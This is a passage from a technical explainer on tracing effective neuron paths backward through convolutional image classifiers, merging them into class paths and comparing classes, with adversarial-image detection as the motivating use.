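# Backward tracing of effective neuron paths in convolutional networks

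## What is an effective path in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network turns the pixels of an image into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat", and predicts the class with the highest score. A single prediction takes millions of multiplications, and the scores don't show which of them mattered. An effective path is an attempt to identify the ones that did. For one image, it is a small subgraph of the network that runs from the predicted class back to the pixels and contains the units and connections that contributed most along the way.

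*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. It starts at the predicted class and works backwards one layer at a time, keeping at each unit the fewest inputs that together supply a chosen share of its value (half, in most of the paper's experiments). Gan, Qiu and colleagues later designed hardware for the trace in *Ptolemy* (2020), and they report that the trace generally keeps fewer than 5% of a network's units even with the share set at 90%. Both groups wanted to detect images altered to fool the network. Images of the same class tend to use the same parts of the network, so an image that reaches a class by an unfamiliar path may have been altered.

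### How a convolutional classifier computes

Each layer of a network outputs an array of numbers, and each number is a neuron. In a convolutional layer, the array has a height, a width and a number of channels, so a neuron is one channel at one position. A synapse connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next, and its weight is a number set during training.

To compute a neuron, the network multiplies each input by the weight on its synapse, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

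value = max(0, Σ input × weight + bias)

Each product of an input and its weight is called a partial sum. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with values 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, weights of 0.8, 1.0 and −0.3, and no bias. The partial sums are 1.6, 0.5 and −0.9, which add up to the neuron's value of 1.2. The largest input reduces the neuron's value, so a trace has to be based on partial sums rather than on the size of the inputs.

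In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input only from its receptive field, which in the tracing papers means the previous layer's neurons within a small window of positions, across all channels. Elsewhere the term often means the patch of the original image that can influence a neuron. All neurons in an output channel apply the same weights, each to its own window. For example, if a layer has 3 × 3 windows, 64 input channels and 28 × 28 output positions, each output channel has 784 neurons and, ignoring the edges, about 450,000 synapses, but only 576 weights. In a convolutional layer, a path that lists synapses is therefore quite different from one that lists weights, though the two are the same in a fully connected layer.

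Pooling layers between some of the convolutions shrink the array by replacing each small window with its maximum or average. The early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and the late ones tend to respond to larger features like wheels and noses. The final layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's value is the logit, the raw score for that class. The backward trace begins at the logit of the predicted class.

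The experiments repeatedly use two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. ResNet-50 has fifty layers, with skip connections that carry some outputs past several later layers. The main tests on both networks use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial images and AUC

An adversarial image is a slightly altered copy of an image that the network classified correctly, but the network assigns the copy to a different class. Gan and colleagues write this condition as C\*(x) = C(x) ≠ C(x′), where C\* is the true class, C is the network's prediction, x is the original and x′ is the altered copy. The change is usually too small for a person to notice, but Gan and colleagues also include visible changes, such as a sticker that causes the network to classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

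A detector of adversarial images gives each image a suspicion score, and the user picks the cut-off above which an image is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more adversarial images but also flags more normal ones by mistake. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial images caught against the share of normal images flagged, over all cut-offs. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would have to accept at a particular cut-off.

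### The analogy with program paths

The word "path" comes from software. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that run from beginning to end without a jump, and represents the possible jumps between them as a control-flow graph. Each run of the program follows a route through this graph. *Efficient Path Profiling* (Ball and Larus, 1996) gives an algorithm for counting these routes efficiently. It assigns numbers to the jumps so that each route from entry to exit has a unique sum. The program keeps the running sum in a register and, at the exit, adds one to the corresponding counter. If the program has loops, the algorithm cuts each jump back to the start of a loop so that the number of routes stays finite. On a standard set of benchmark programs, counting routes added 31% to the running time on average, compared with 16% for counting individual jumps.

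Route counts take extra overhead to collect, but they contain information that jump counts do not. In their example, a routine with six possible routes runs 270 times. Following the most frequent jump out of each block leads to a route that ran 60 times, although another route ran 100 times. A different mix of routes would have produced the same jump counts. The benchmark programs each executed only 2,696 distinct routes on average, out of millions of possible ones, so a profile of the routes in use is far smaller than a list of all possible routes.

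Qiu and colleagues apply this idea by treating the network as a graph, with neurons in place of basic blocks and synapses in place of jumps. The analogy is fairly loose, because one run through a loop-free routine follows a single chain of blocks, whereas one image's effective path includes many neurons in each layer. The union of several images' paths also records which synapses occurred but not which ones occurred together, so in Ball and Larus's terms it is closer to a record of jumps than to a record of routes.

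Unlike a program, which skips the blocks it does not need, a network normally computes every neuron for every image. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the code underneath a network does contain branches, but these depend mostly on matrix sizes, so different inputs often execute the same lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested fifteen networks for images, driving and malware detection. Ten random test inputs executed 100% of the code in every network, while activating between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

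The number of neurons that count as "active" depends heavily on the activation threshold, though. Pei and colleagues found that coverage fell as they raised the threshold, whichever method they used to choose test inputs. Odena and Goodfellow, who count a neuron as covered if any input gives it a positive value, cite a result in which 25 random images of handwritten digits covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. The highest coverage Pei and colleagues obtained for digits with their ten inputs was 33.1%. The networks and the number of images differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the proportion of a network that is "active" doesn't depend on the network alone.

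Even with a crude threshold, which neurons count as activated depends partly on the image's class. Pei and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, using 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits. Each image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. Same-digit pairs shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for different-digit pairs.

An effective path also needs a threshold, but the threshold applies to a neuron's contribution to neurons already on the path rather than to its value alone. A neuron with a high value may feed only into tiny weights, or into neurons that have no bearing on the predicted class. The experimenter chooses the cumulative threshold θ, which is the share of a neuron's value that its selected inputs must supply. This choice determines where the path stops widening.

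### The predecessor: critical data routing paths

A year before effective paths, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, had already proposed a path for each image. Their critical data routing path, or CDRP, comes from an optimisation. They attach a gate to each output channel of the chosen layers, a non-negative number that multiplies everything in the channel. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it as it is. For one image, they then look for gates that minimise

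L(original prediction, gated prediction) + γ × (sum of all gates)

The first term is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities of the original network and those of the gated one, and it penalises gates that change the prediction. The second pushes gates towards zero, with γ set at 0.05. All gates start at 1. The procedure runs 30 gradient descent steps on the same image and holds the gates between 0 and 10. Gates can exceed 1 because the remaining channels may need amplifying once others are removed. The procedure keeps the gates with the lowest loss among the steps that leave the top class unchanged. If no step does, it resets every gate to 1 and treats the entire network as the path.

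The gates seem to find channels that matter. On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, Wang and colleagues kept an average of 13.5% of the channels, and the share of images whose true class was among the network's top five guesses fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. When they instead kept the rest of the network and switched off only the 1% of each path's channels with the highest gates, top-one accuracy fell by 33.84%.

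Each image gets a list of gate values, one per gated channel. According to their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues put gates on AlexNet's five convolutional layers and on the outputs of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks. Adding up the channels gives 1,152 values for AlexNet (in its common single-processor version) and 15,104 for ResNet-50.

Qiu and colleagues set out to remove two drawbacks of this method. It is slow because each new image needs its own optimisation, which took nearly two minutes on AlexNet by their timing. Its paths also cannot be merged directly. A channel may have a gate of 0.3 for one cat image and 4 for another, with no obvious single value for "cat", so a description of the class grows with each image added. An effective path only records whether each neuron or synapse is included, so the paths of a thousand cat images can be combined by taking their union. Qiu and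 colleagues also argue that CDRPs have too many dimensions, making them harder to interpret and less able to cope with unfamiliar attacks.

The complaint about speed is fair, although "retraining" overstates what happens, since the optimisation adjusts only the gates, not the network's weights. The complaint about merging applies to CDRPs as Wang and colleagues used them, but less clearly to CDRPs in general. Wang and colleagues mention that a cut-off turns the gates into a binary mask, and such masks could be merged by union just as well. They kept the continuous values because these contain more information. An effective path has far more dimensions than a CDRP, with an entry for every neuron or synapse, but Qiu and colleagues compute only a handful of similarity scores from it for their detector.

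A CDRP has to reproduce the network's prediction with the unwanted channels turned down, so the method tests its selection on the network as it selects channels. A backward trace calculates contributions from an ordinary forward pass and doesn't test what would happen without the neurons it leaves out. But it gives much finer detail, because it can select one position in a channel and drop the rest.

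### One vocabulary for two papers

The two main papers share four authors and a method but differ in their terms. The first column below gives the common set.

| Term | Meaning | Qiu and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective path | What the trace selects for one image | Effective path: neurons, synapses and weights | Activation path: neurons only |
| Neuron on the path | A neuron that the trace selects | Critical or active neuron | Important neuron |
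| Partial sum | One input times its weight | No name; the product of a "weight and input neuron pair" | Partial sum |
| Class path | Union over the correctly classified training images of a class | Per-class effective path | Class path, or canary path |
| Overall path | Union over the whole training set | Overall effective path | No equivalent |
| Cumulative threshold (θ) | Share of a neuron's value that the selected inputs must supply | θ | Cumulative threshold |
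| Absolute threshold (φ) | Fixed value for judging each partial sum or activation on its own | No equivalent | Absolute threshold |

The first row doesn't show a difference in how paths are represented. Gan and colleagues store a path as a string of bits, one per neuron, which is compact and easy to compare in hardware. If two images select the same neurons but different synapses, their paths are identical in this form but different in the form that Qiu and colleagues use.

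Other authors use similar terms differently. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) call a set of whole filters a "critical path", where a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. For each class, they use averages over its images to choose which filters to keep, about 10% in each of the last six convolutional layers, and leave all earlier layers intact. The result is a smaller network that recognises only that class. They don't trace individual images, and they use "neuron" to mean an entire channel.

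## How does the backward trace select neurons and synapses for one image?

The trace runs after an ordinary forward pass has given every neuron a value. It starts at the predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong. If the network classifies an altered stop sign as a yield sign, the trace starts at "yield sign".

### The selection rule

Take a single neuron j with the value yⱼ. Its input k has the value xₖ, and the synapse between them has the weight wₖⱼ, so the partial sum is xₖwₖⱼ. In slightly simplified notation, Qiu and colleagues choose a set of inputs Kⱼ by solving

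minimise |Kⱼ| subject to Σ xₖwₖⱼ ≥ θyⱼ  (1)

Here |Kⱼ| is the number of inputs in the set, the sum covers only those inputs, and θ is the cumulative threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The selected inputs together have to reach the target on the right-hand side.

Two more formulas turn these choices into a path. N(l) stands for the neurons on the path in layer l, and S(l) for the synapses on the path that lead into layer l. In the last layer, N contains only the neuron for the predicted class. From there down,

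N(l − 1) = the union of Kⱼ over all neurons j in N(l)  (2)

S(l) = all synapses from k to j, where j is in N(l) and k is in Kⱼ  (3)

A weight is on the path if it belongs to a synapse in S(l). The neurons, synapses and weights from all layers make up the effective path.

As a procedure, this amounts to six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and put the neuron for the predicted class on the path.
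2. Calculate that neuron's partial sums and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up from the top of the list, and stop as soon as the running total reaches θ times the neuron's value. Put the inputs counted so far on the path, along with their synapses.
4. Move down one layer and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each neuron just added, with a separate list and a separate target for each.
5. Take the union of the results. An input that several neurons have selected appears once as a neuron, but each of its selected synapses appears separately.
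6. Continue layer by layer until the selected inputs are pixels.

Sorting the partial sums from largest to smallest solves Formula 1 without a search through every possible set of inputs, of which a neuron with 576 inputs has more than 10¹⁷³. If the three largest partial sums fall short of the target, any other three do too, so the smallest adequate set must have at least four members. The same reasoning works for any number, so adding partial sums in sorted order until the total reaches the target gives a set of the smallest possible size. If equal partial sums lie on either side of the cut-off, the program's sort order decides which are included.

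All values of θ use the same sorted list, so raising θ can only add inputs. The path at θ = 0.5 therefore lies inside the path at θ = 0.9. Each added neuron brings in its own inputs, which widens the path in all the layers below. This makes the trace slower, as Gan and colleagues measured.

Gan and colleagues illustrate the rule with a fully connected neuron whose value is 0.46. At θ = 0.6 the target is 0.276, and the trace keeps two inputs whose partial sums add up to 0.3, about 65% of the neuron's value. One of the two inputs has a value of only 0.1, but its weight makes up for it. (They also describe cheaper variants, which compare each partial sum with a fixed number or select neurons on the way forward through the network.)

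### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron has no bias and four inputs, with partial sums of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.7, so its value is 2.0. The table shows what the trace keeps at four settings of θ.

| θ | Target | Partial sums kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 and 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 and 0.8 | 2.3 |

At θ = 1.0, the trace keeps only two of the four inputs. The two largest partial sums together already exceed the neuron's full value, because that value includes a deduction of 0.7 that the trace never counts.

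If a neuron has a positive value and no bias, the trace never keeps a negative partial sum. The neuron's value equals the positive partial sums minus the size of the negative ones, so the positive ones alone add up to at least the full value, and the running total reaches the target before the list gets to a negative one. The trace leaves out inputs with a value of zero for the same reason, because their partial sums are zero. After a ReLU, every hidden neuron on a path is therefore active, and every selected synapse from a hidden neuron has a positive weight. Whether it is sensible to ignore the inputs that lower a neuron's value is a separate question, and it affects what a path can explain.

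The target is a share θ of the neuron's net value, which can be much smaller than the positive and negative totals that produce it. For example, a neuron with 100 partial sums of 1 and 98 partial sums of −1 has a value of 2. At θ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the trace keeps only one of the 100 inputs that each contribute 1. A short list of inputs can therefore mean either that one input dominated the neuron or that large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled.

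In the row for θ = 0.75, the largest partial sum exactly reaches the target of 1.5. If that partial sum were 1.49, the neuron's value would be 1.99 and the target 1.4925, so the trace would need a second input. A tiny change in the image can therefore add or remove a neuron, along with everything selected because of it in earlier layers. The path thus does not vary smoothly with the image, although most such changes will be small relative to a path with thousands of elements.

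### Tracing a small network

The same four partial sums can serve as the last layer of a small classifier. The neuron is now the logit for "cat", the predicted class, and its inputs are four hidden neurons, A to D.

| Hidden neuron | Value | Weight to "cat" | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

At θ = 0.9, the trace keeps A and B. It then needs the partial sums that each received from the four-pixel image.

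| Pixel | Value | Partial sum into A | Partial sum into B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Q | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| S | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The target for A is 2.7. Pixel Q supplies only 2.4, so the trace adds P, which brings the total to 2.9. The target for B is 0.9, and the trace keeps R and P, which total 1.1. Together, the two selections contain P, Q and R.

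The full path contains the "cat" neuron, two of the four hidden neurons, three of the four pixels, and six synapses: A and B to "cat", P and Q to A, and P and R to B. The synapse from R to A is not on the path because A reached its target without R. A list of neurons alone would not show this omission, since R and A are both on the path.

C is not in the path, even though its value is twice B's, because little of that value reaches "cat". The trace doesn't calculate any partial sums for C or D. At θ = 0.5, the path shrinks to a single chain because A alone is enough for "cat" and Q alone is enough for A.

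### Convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections

In a convolutional layer, Qiu and colleagues rank only the inputs in a neuron's receptive field. With 3 × 3 windows and 64 input channels, they rank 576 partial sums for each neuron on the path. Windows that extend past the edge of the array usually contain padding zeros, which the trace never selects.

Neighbouring neurons have overlapping windows. With a 3 × 3 window, two neurons one position apart in the same channel share six of nine positions, or 384 of their 576 inputs. Each shared input sits at a different place in each window, so it reaches the two neurons through different weights, and the trace might keep it for one neuron but not the other.

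The fraction of a layer on the path depends on whether synapses or weights are counted, so a density figure is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Suppose ten neurons in an output channel of 28 × 28 positions are on the path, and the trace selects 30 inputs for each. The channel then has 300 selected synapses out of about 450,000, or 0.07%. If those synapses all use different weights, they cover 300 of the channel's 576 weights, or 52%. If the trace selects the same 30 window positions for all ten neurons, the synapses cover only 30 weights, or 5%.

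In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues extend the trace to pooling layers and skip connections. Neither has trained weights in the simplest case, but both fit formula 1 with fixed weights.

In a max pooling layer, the largest input in each window supplies the whole output, so the path passes through only that neuron for any θ above zero.

In average pooling, each of the m inputs in a window has a weight of 1/m, so ranking inputs by partial sum is the same as ranking them by value. If a window contains 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the partial sums are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first input is enough at θ = 0.5, but θ = 0.9 requires all four, because the first three add up to 1.75 and the threshold is 1.8. Average pooling can widen a path considerably when the values are similar. ResNet-50 normally averages each channel over 7 × 7 positions just before its final layer. If all 49 values were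 equal, θ = 0.5 would keep 25 of them for every channel on the path.

A skip connection adds a block's input to the output of the block's convolutions, with a weight of 1 on each. If the convolutions supply 0.9 and the skip connection supplies 0.6, the total is 1.5. The path goes through only the convolutions at θ = 0.5, and through both the convolutions and the skip connection at θ = 0.9. If the convolutions supply −0.4 and the skip connection supplies 1.0, the total is 0.6 and the path goes through only the skip connection at either value of θ. The convolutions then contribute no synapses to the path for that neuron. Parts of a path through ResNet-50 can therefore bypass many of the network's fifty layers.

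### Biases, normalisation and non-positive logits

Formula 1 leaves out some features of real networks. Qiu and colleagues don't discuss biases, batch normalisation or predicted logits of zero or below. Gan and colleagues released code with a separate extraction function for each type of operation, and according to its instructions, anyone who adds a new type should write a function for it. How these cases are handled therefore depends on the implementation, and it can change the path.

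A bias is part of a neuron's value but doesn't come from any input. If the earlier neuron, with partial sums of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.7, has a bias of −1.2, its value drops from 2.0 to 0.8. At θ = 0.9 the target is then 0.72, so one input is enough instead of two. With a bias of +2.0, the value is 4.0 and the target is 3.6. The positive partial sums total only 2.7, so no set of inputs satisfies the rule.

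The target is out of reach when the bias is greater than M + P(1 − θ)/θ, where P is the total of the positive partial sums and M is the total size of the negative ones. At θ = 0.5, the bias would have to exceed M + P, which is the sum of the partial sums' absolute values. At θ = 0.9, it would only have to exceed M + P/9. The problem is therefore much less likely at the usual setting of 0.5, although it could still affect neurons that respond weakly to an image.

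An implementation could avoid this problem by subtracting the bias before setting the target, so that the selected inputs must supply a share of the inputs' total contribution. This works for most neurons, but if the bias is larger than the neuron's value, the inputs' total contribution is negative, so the target is also negative and the trace selects nothing.

Batch normalisation raises a similar issue. After a convolution, it subtracts a stored average from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. All four numbers are fixed once training ends, so the step is equivalent to rescaling the convolution's weights and changing its bias. ResNet-50 has such a step after each convolution, and the original AlexNet has none. A trace that calculates partial sums from the original weights ranks contributions to the convolution's total,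 while one that uses the rescaled weights ranks contributions to the value the next layer receives. Both give the same order of inputs when the learned scale is positive, though the target may differ. A negative scale reverses the order, because inputs that lowered the convolution's total raised the neuron's final value.

The trace can also fail at its starting point, the predicted logit. This logit only has to be higher than the others, so it can be zero or negative, which makes the target θyⱼ zero or negative too. The smallest adequate set of inputs is then the empty set, because its total of zero meets the target, and the path ends at the logit. In a network with ReLUs and no biases, this can happen only at the logit, because all hidden neurons on a path have positive values. It's probably uncommon for confident predictions among 1,000 classes, but an implementation still needs a rule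 for it, such as keeping the largest partial sum regardless.

A classifier converts its logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Adding 5 to every logit therefore changes no probability or prediction, but it does change the trace's target if the target includes the bias. Similarly, a hidden neuron that adds 3 to every class's logit has no effect on which class is predicted, but it may well be the first input that the trace selects, because the trace explains the size of the highest logit and not its lead over the second-highest logit.

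### What the threshold guarantees

With θ = 0.9, each neuron's selected inputs supply 90% of its value, given the values those inputs had in the complete network. This does not mean that the path as a whole accounts for 90% of the prediction. If the rest of the network were removed, the selected inputs would lose some of their own inputs, and their values would change.

In a network with ReLUs, no biases and positive values for all traced neurons, we can work out how much could be lost if we remove every synapse that is not on the path and then run the unaltered image through what remains.

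- In the first layer, each traced neuron keeps at least θ of its original value, since its selected pixels are unchanged.
- In the second layer, the selected inputs would supply at least θ of each traced neuron's value if they were intact. But each may have fallen to θ of its original value, so the guarantee falls to θ × θ.
- Each further layer multiplies the guarantee by θ again. After L layers, the remaining network is guaranteed to produce only θ to the power L of the original logit.

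The middle step relies on the selected synapses having positive weights, so that a change of sign can't offset or worsen a reduction in input. For eight layers, the guaranteed share of the logit is 1/256, or about 0.4%, at θ = 0.5 and about 43% at θ = 0.9. Guaranteeing half would require θ to be about 0.917. Max pooling doesn't lower the bound, because the selected input supplies the whole output, but average pooling counts as another layer. For fifty layers at θ = 0.5, the bound is less than one part in 10¹⁵, which is too small to be useful in practice.

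These figures are derived for the worst case, not measured on a network. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, but it also has biases, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. The small "cat" network keeps much more of its logit than the guaranteed minimum. At θ = 0.5, the minimum is 25%, but the single remaining chain gives a logit of 1.2, or 60% of the original 2.0. At θ = 0.9, the remaining network gives 2.33, which is more than the original because the trace has dropped the negative contributions.

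The example does well because it has so few inputs. One large partial sum can overshoot the target by a wide margin, whereas selection from many small ones stops just past it. If a traced neuron keeps m inputs, the last contributes no more than the average of the earlier ones, whose sum fell short of the target. The selected total is therefore less than θ × m/(m − 1) of the neuron's value. With ten inputs and θ = 0.5, this is under 56%. If every traced neuron in an eight-layer network kept at least ten inputs, the remaining network would produce less than 1% of the original logit. Under the same assumptions, the worst case could be fairly close to the normal one in wide layers.

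This matters if the path is treated as a small working network inside the large one, but not if it is used as a fingerprint of an image, because a detector compares sets of selected neurons and never runs the reduced network. Even if the reduced network preserved the whole logit for "cat", it might not still rank "cat" above "dog", because the trace doesn't follow the other classes.

The bound also requires a list of synapses. If a path lists only neurons, as Gan and colleagues' paths do, the natural way to rebuild the network is to keep every synapse between the selected neurons. Some of those synapses may be negative. Suppose a neuron has partial sums of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, which add up to 1.0. At θ = 0.5, the trace keeps one of the positive inputs. The fourth input may also be on the path because the trace selected it for another neuron in the same layer. In the rebuilt network, the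 first neuron then receives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Rebuilding the network this way therefore doesn't guarantee that any share of the original logit survives, whatever the value of θ.

Other methods set the target in every layer relative to the network's final output. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives each neuron a relevance score that estimates its contribution to the final decision. In each layer, it then keeps the smallest set of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than a fraction α of the network's output for that image, so the threshold is the same at every depth. *NPC* (2022) also sorts the neurons in each layer by relevance and treats only those with positive relevance as critical. The number of neurons it keeps can vary between images at the same α, as it does for effective paths.

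Both methods select neurons from a single list per layer and do not select synapses. The ranking does not ensure that a chosen neuron's main inputs are also chosen. A set of neurons with 90% of the relevance may not reproduce 90% of the output on its own, because relevance scores, like partial sums, describe the complete network. The backward trace uses only the values and weights from the forward pass, without relevance scores, and selects each neuron together with the inputs that account for a known share of its value.

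## How are image paths merged into a class path, and how different are the classes?

One image's path depends on the image's pose, lighting and background as well as its class. To get a path for the class, Qiu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both take the union of many images' paths. A neuron or synapse belongs to the class path if it is on at least one of those paths.

### The union rule

For class c, the class path is

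P(c) = P(x₁) ∪ P(x₂) ∪ … ∪ P(xₙ)  (4)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images of class c that the network classifies correctly. If each path is a string of bits, with a 1 for every element on the path, the union is a bitwise OR: a bit of the class path is 1 if it is 1 for any of the images. The class path takes up no more memory than a single image's path, however many images go into it.

The merge excludes misclassified images because their paths start at the wrong class. The path of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog is a poor example of either class. *NPC* groups its training images by predicted class, so its merged paths include those of some misclassified images.

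An OR gives the same result in any order, so several machines can each merge part of the training set, and a user can add new images later without tracing the old ones again. Removing an image is harder, because the class path doesn't record which images supplied each bit. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the user has to trace every image again. Gan and colleagues warn users of their code that generating class paths usually takes a long time, and offer the ones from their paper for download.

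Gan and colleagues report that a class path starts to saturate at around 100 images. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, so most of the path is in place after a tenth of them. The researchers don't stop the merging by hand, and they report that adding more images doesn't turn every bit into a 1.

If a share q of a class's images use an element, the chance that it is on the class path after n images is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. After 100 images, this chance is 99.4% for an element that 5% of images use, 63% for one that 1% use, and about 10% for one that 0.1% use. The class path will therefore keep gaining rare elements long after its growth looks flat.

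The saturation also suggests that images of a class reuse many of the same neurons. If each image used a random 5% of the network, 100 images would cover 99.4% of it. But this reuse may not be specific to the class, since images of every class might use the same neurons.

### What a union loses

Suppose a class has three training images and the network has seven elements, A to G.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
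|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of images | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three images use A and only one uses C, but the class path has a 1 for both, so it doesn't record how typical an element is.

The class path also doesn't record which elements occur together in an image. A new image that uses C, D and E fits entirely inside the class path, although no training image uses any two of those elements together. Three images with the paths A–B, C–D and E–F would have produced the same class path.

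Image 3 is atypical, perhaps a cat in a costume. It adds E and F to the class path, which would otherwise have four elements instead of six. Adding more images of ordinary cats cannot remove E and F. A wrongly labelled image can have the same effect if the network has memorised its label.

*NPC* keeps some of this information. It also takes a union, but it weights each neuron by the share of images that use it and drops neurons whose weight is not above a threshold β. With β = 0.6, only A and B remain in the example. Before merging, it can also use the k-means algorithm to group the images of a class into clusters with similar paths, and then build a separate path for each cluster. If images 1 and 2 form one cluster and image 3 forms another, the same β leaves A and B for the first cluster and A, E and F for the second. Weighting requires a count for every neuron instead of a single bit,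 and clustering requires choosing how many clusters to use.

A plain union of image paths does not show how many images share each neuron, which *NPC* counts. In a version of AlexNet that classifies house numbers, one image's path contains 23.0% of the neurons in a layer on average. Only 5.7% of neurons are on the paths of more than 90% of a class's images, so most of a typical path is not common to the whole class. Paths are much more uniform in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where one image's path contains 12.8% of neurons and 10.4% are on the paths of more than 90% of a class's images. These paths come from relevance scores, so the proportions may differ for effective paths.

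### How much two classes overlap

Qiu and colleagues compare class paths using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements on both paths divided by the number on at least one:

J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|  (5)

Similarity ranges from 0 for paths with nothing in common to 1 for identical paths. If one class path contains elements A to F and another contains A, B, C and G, they share three of seven distinct elements, so their similarity is 0.43.

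Two class paths of equal size with a similarity of 0.5 share two thirds of each path, because the similarity divides the shared part by the union of the paths, which is larger than either one. In general, two paths of equal size with similarity J share 2J/(1 + J) of each path. Differences in size also lower the similarity. A path half the size of another can't score above 0.5, even if the larger path contains all of it.

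| Network | Data | What is counted | Average similarity | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | Synapses | About 0.5 | Digit 1 near 0.35; digits 5 and 8 at 0.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Neurons | 0.362 | Maximum 0.382 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Neurons | 0.376 | Maximum 0.409 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | Neurons | 0.415 | |
| Inception-V4 | ImageNet | Neurons | 0.288 | |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Neurons | 0.612 | Maximum 0.651 |

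The LeNet figures are from Qiu and colleagues, and the rest are from Gan and colleagues, who used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes for AlexNet and ResNet50. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

The similarities between the digits' paths fit the digits' shapes. A 1 is usually a single stroke, while a 5 and an 8 have curves in similar places. However, a 1 also covers few pixels, so its path may simply be smaller, which would lower its similarity to every other digit's path.

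Qiu and colleagues also found that related classes have more similar paths. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, such as household furniture, and class paths overlap more within a superclass than across superclasses. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. Their class circuits are sets of connections that preserve a network's ability to recognise a class. To test a connection, they replace its signal with the signal from a copy of the photograph with the object painted out, and they remove the connection if the class's logit barely changes. Circuits for related classes, such as two dog breeds, have higher Jaccard similarity than circuits for unrelated classes. Circuits for the same class also vary between runs, so some of the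 difference between two classes may come from the search for circuits.

The rows of the table are not all comparable. A neuron count ignores differences in synapses, so it tends to make paths look more alike. It's unclear whether the neuron figures are Jaccard similarities, because Gan and colleagues give a formula for comparing an image's path with a class path, but not for comparing two class paths. If they divided the number of shared neurons by the size of one path, and the paths were of equal size, AlexNet's 0.362 would correspond to a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.22. In a later attack experiment, they report similarities between original and target classes from 0.0 to 0.34, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.362 if both use the same measure and the same kind of path.

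Gan and colleagues attribute the high figure for CIFAR-10 to its classes, which include similar animals such as cats and dogs, whereas ten random ImageNet classes are likely to have little in common. They add ResNet50 to make the comparison between datasets fairer. Their explanation is reasonable, but path density could also contribute. They say elsewhere that ResNet18 has a higher density of important neurons than AlexNet, and denser paths overlap more regardless of the classes. CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 training images per class, about five times as many as ImageNet, so rare neurons are more likely to be included in a class path.

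The ImageNet similarities vary little. For AlexNet, 90% of the class pairs are at or below 0.366, barely above the average of 0.362. The highest similarity Gan and colleagues found across all 1,000 classes was 0.44, even though ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from neurons that many classes use, rather than from resemblances between particular classes.

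### Differences within a class

It would help to know how similar two class paths are when built from separate halves of the same class's images. That similarity would be a realistic maximum for two different classes, and it should be high if class paths do saturate at 100 images.

*NPC* compares the paths of individual images. For the small digit classifier, two images of the same digit have an average path similarity of 0.628, compared with 0.391 for images of different digits. But images from different clusters of the same digit average 0.381, so their paths are no more alike than those of different digits. The house-number network shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.298 between clusters of the same class and 0.300 between classes.

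The clustering produces part of this effect, because k-means puts images with dissimilar paths into different clusters. Even so, the paths of different groups of images within a class can be only slightly more similar than the paths of separate classes. A union merges these groups, so the class path combines elements that no single image would use together.

### Merging one class after another

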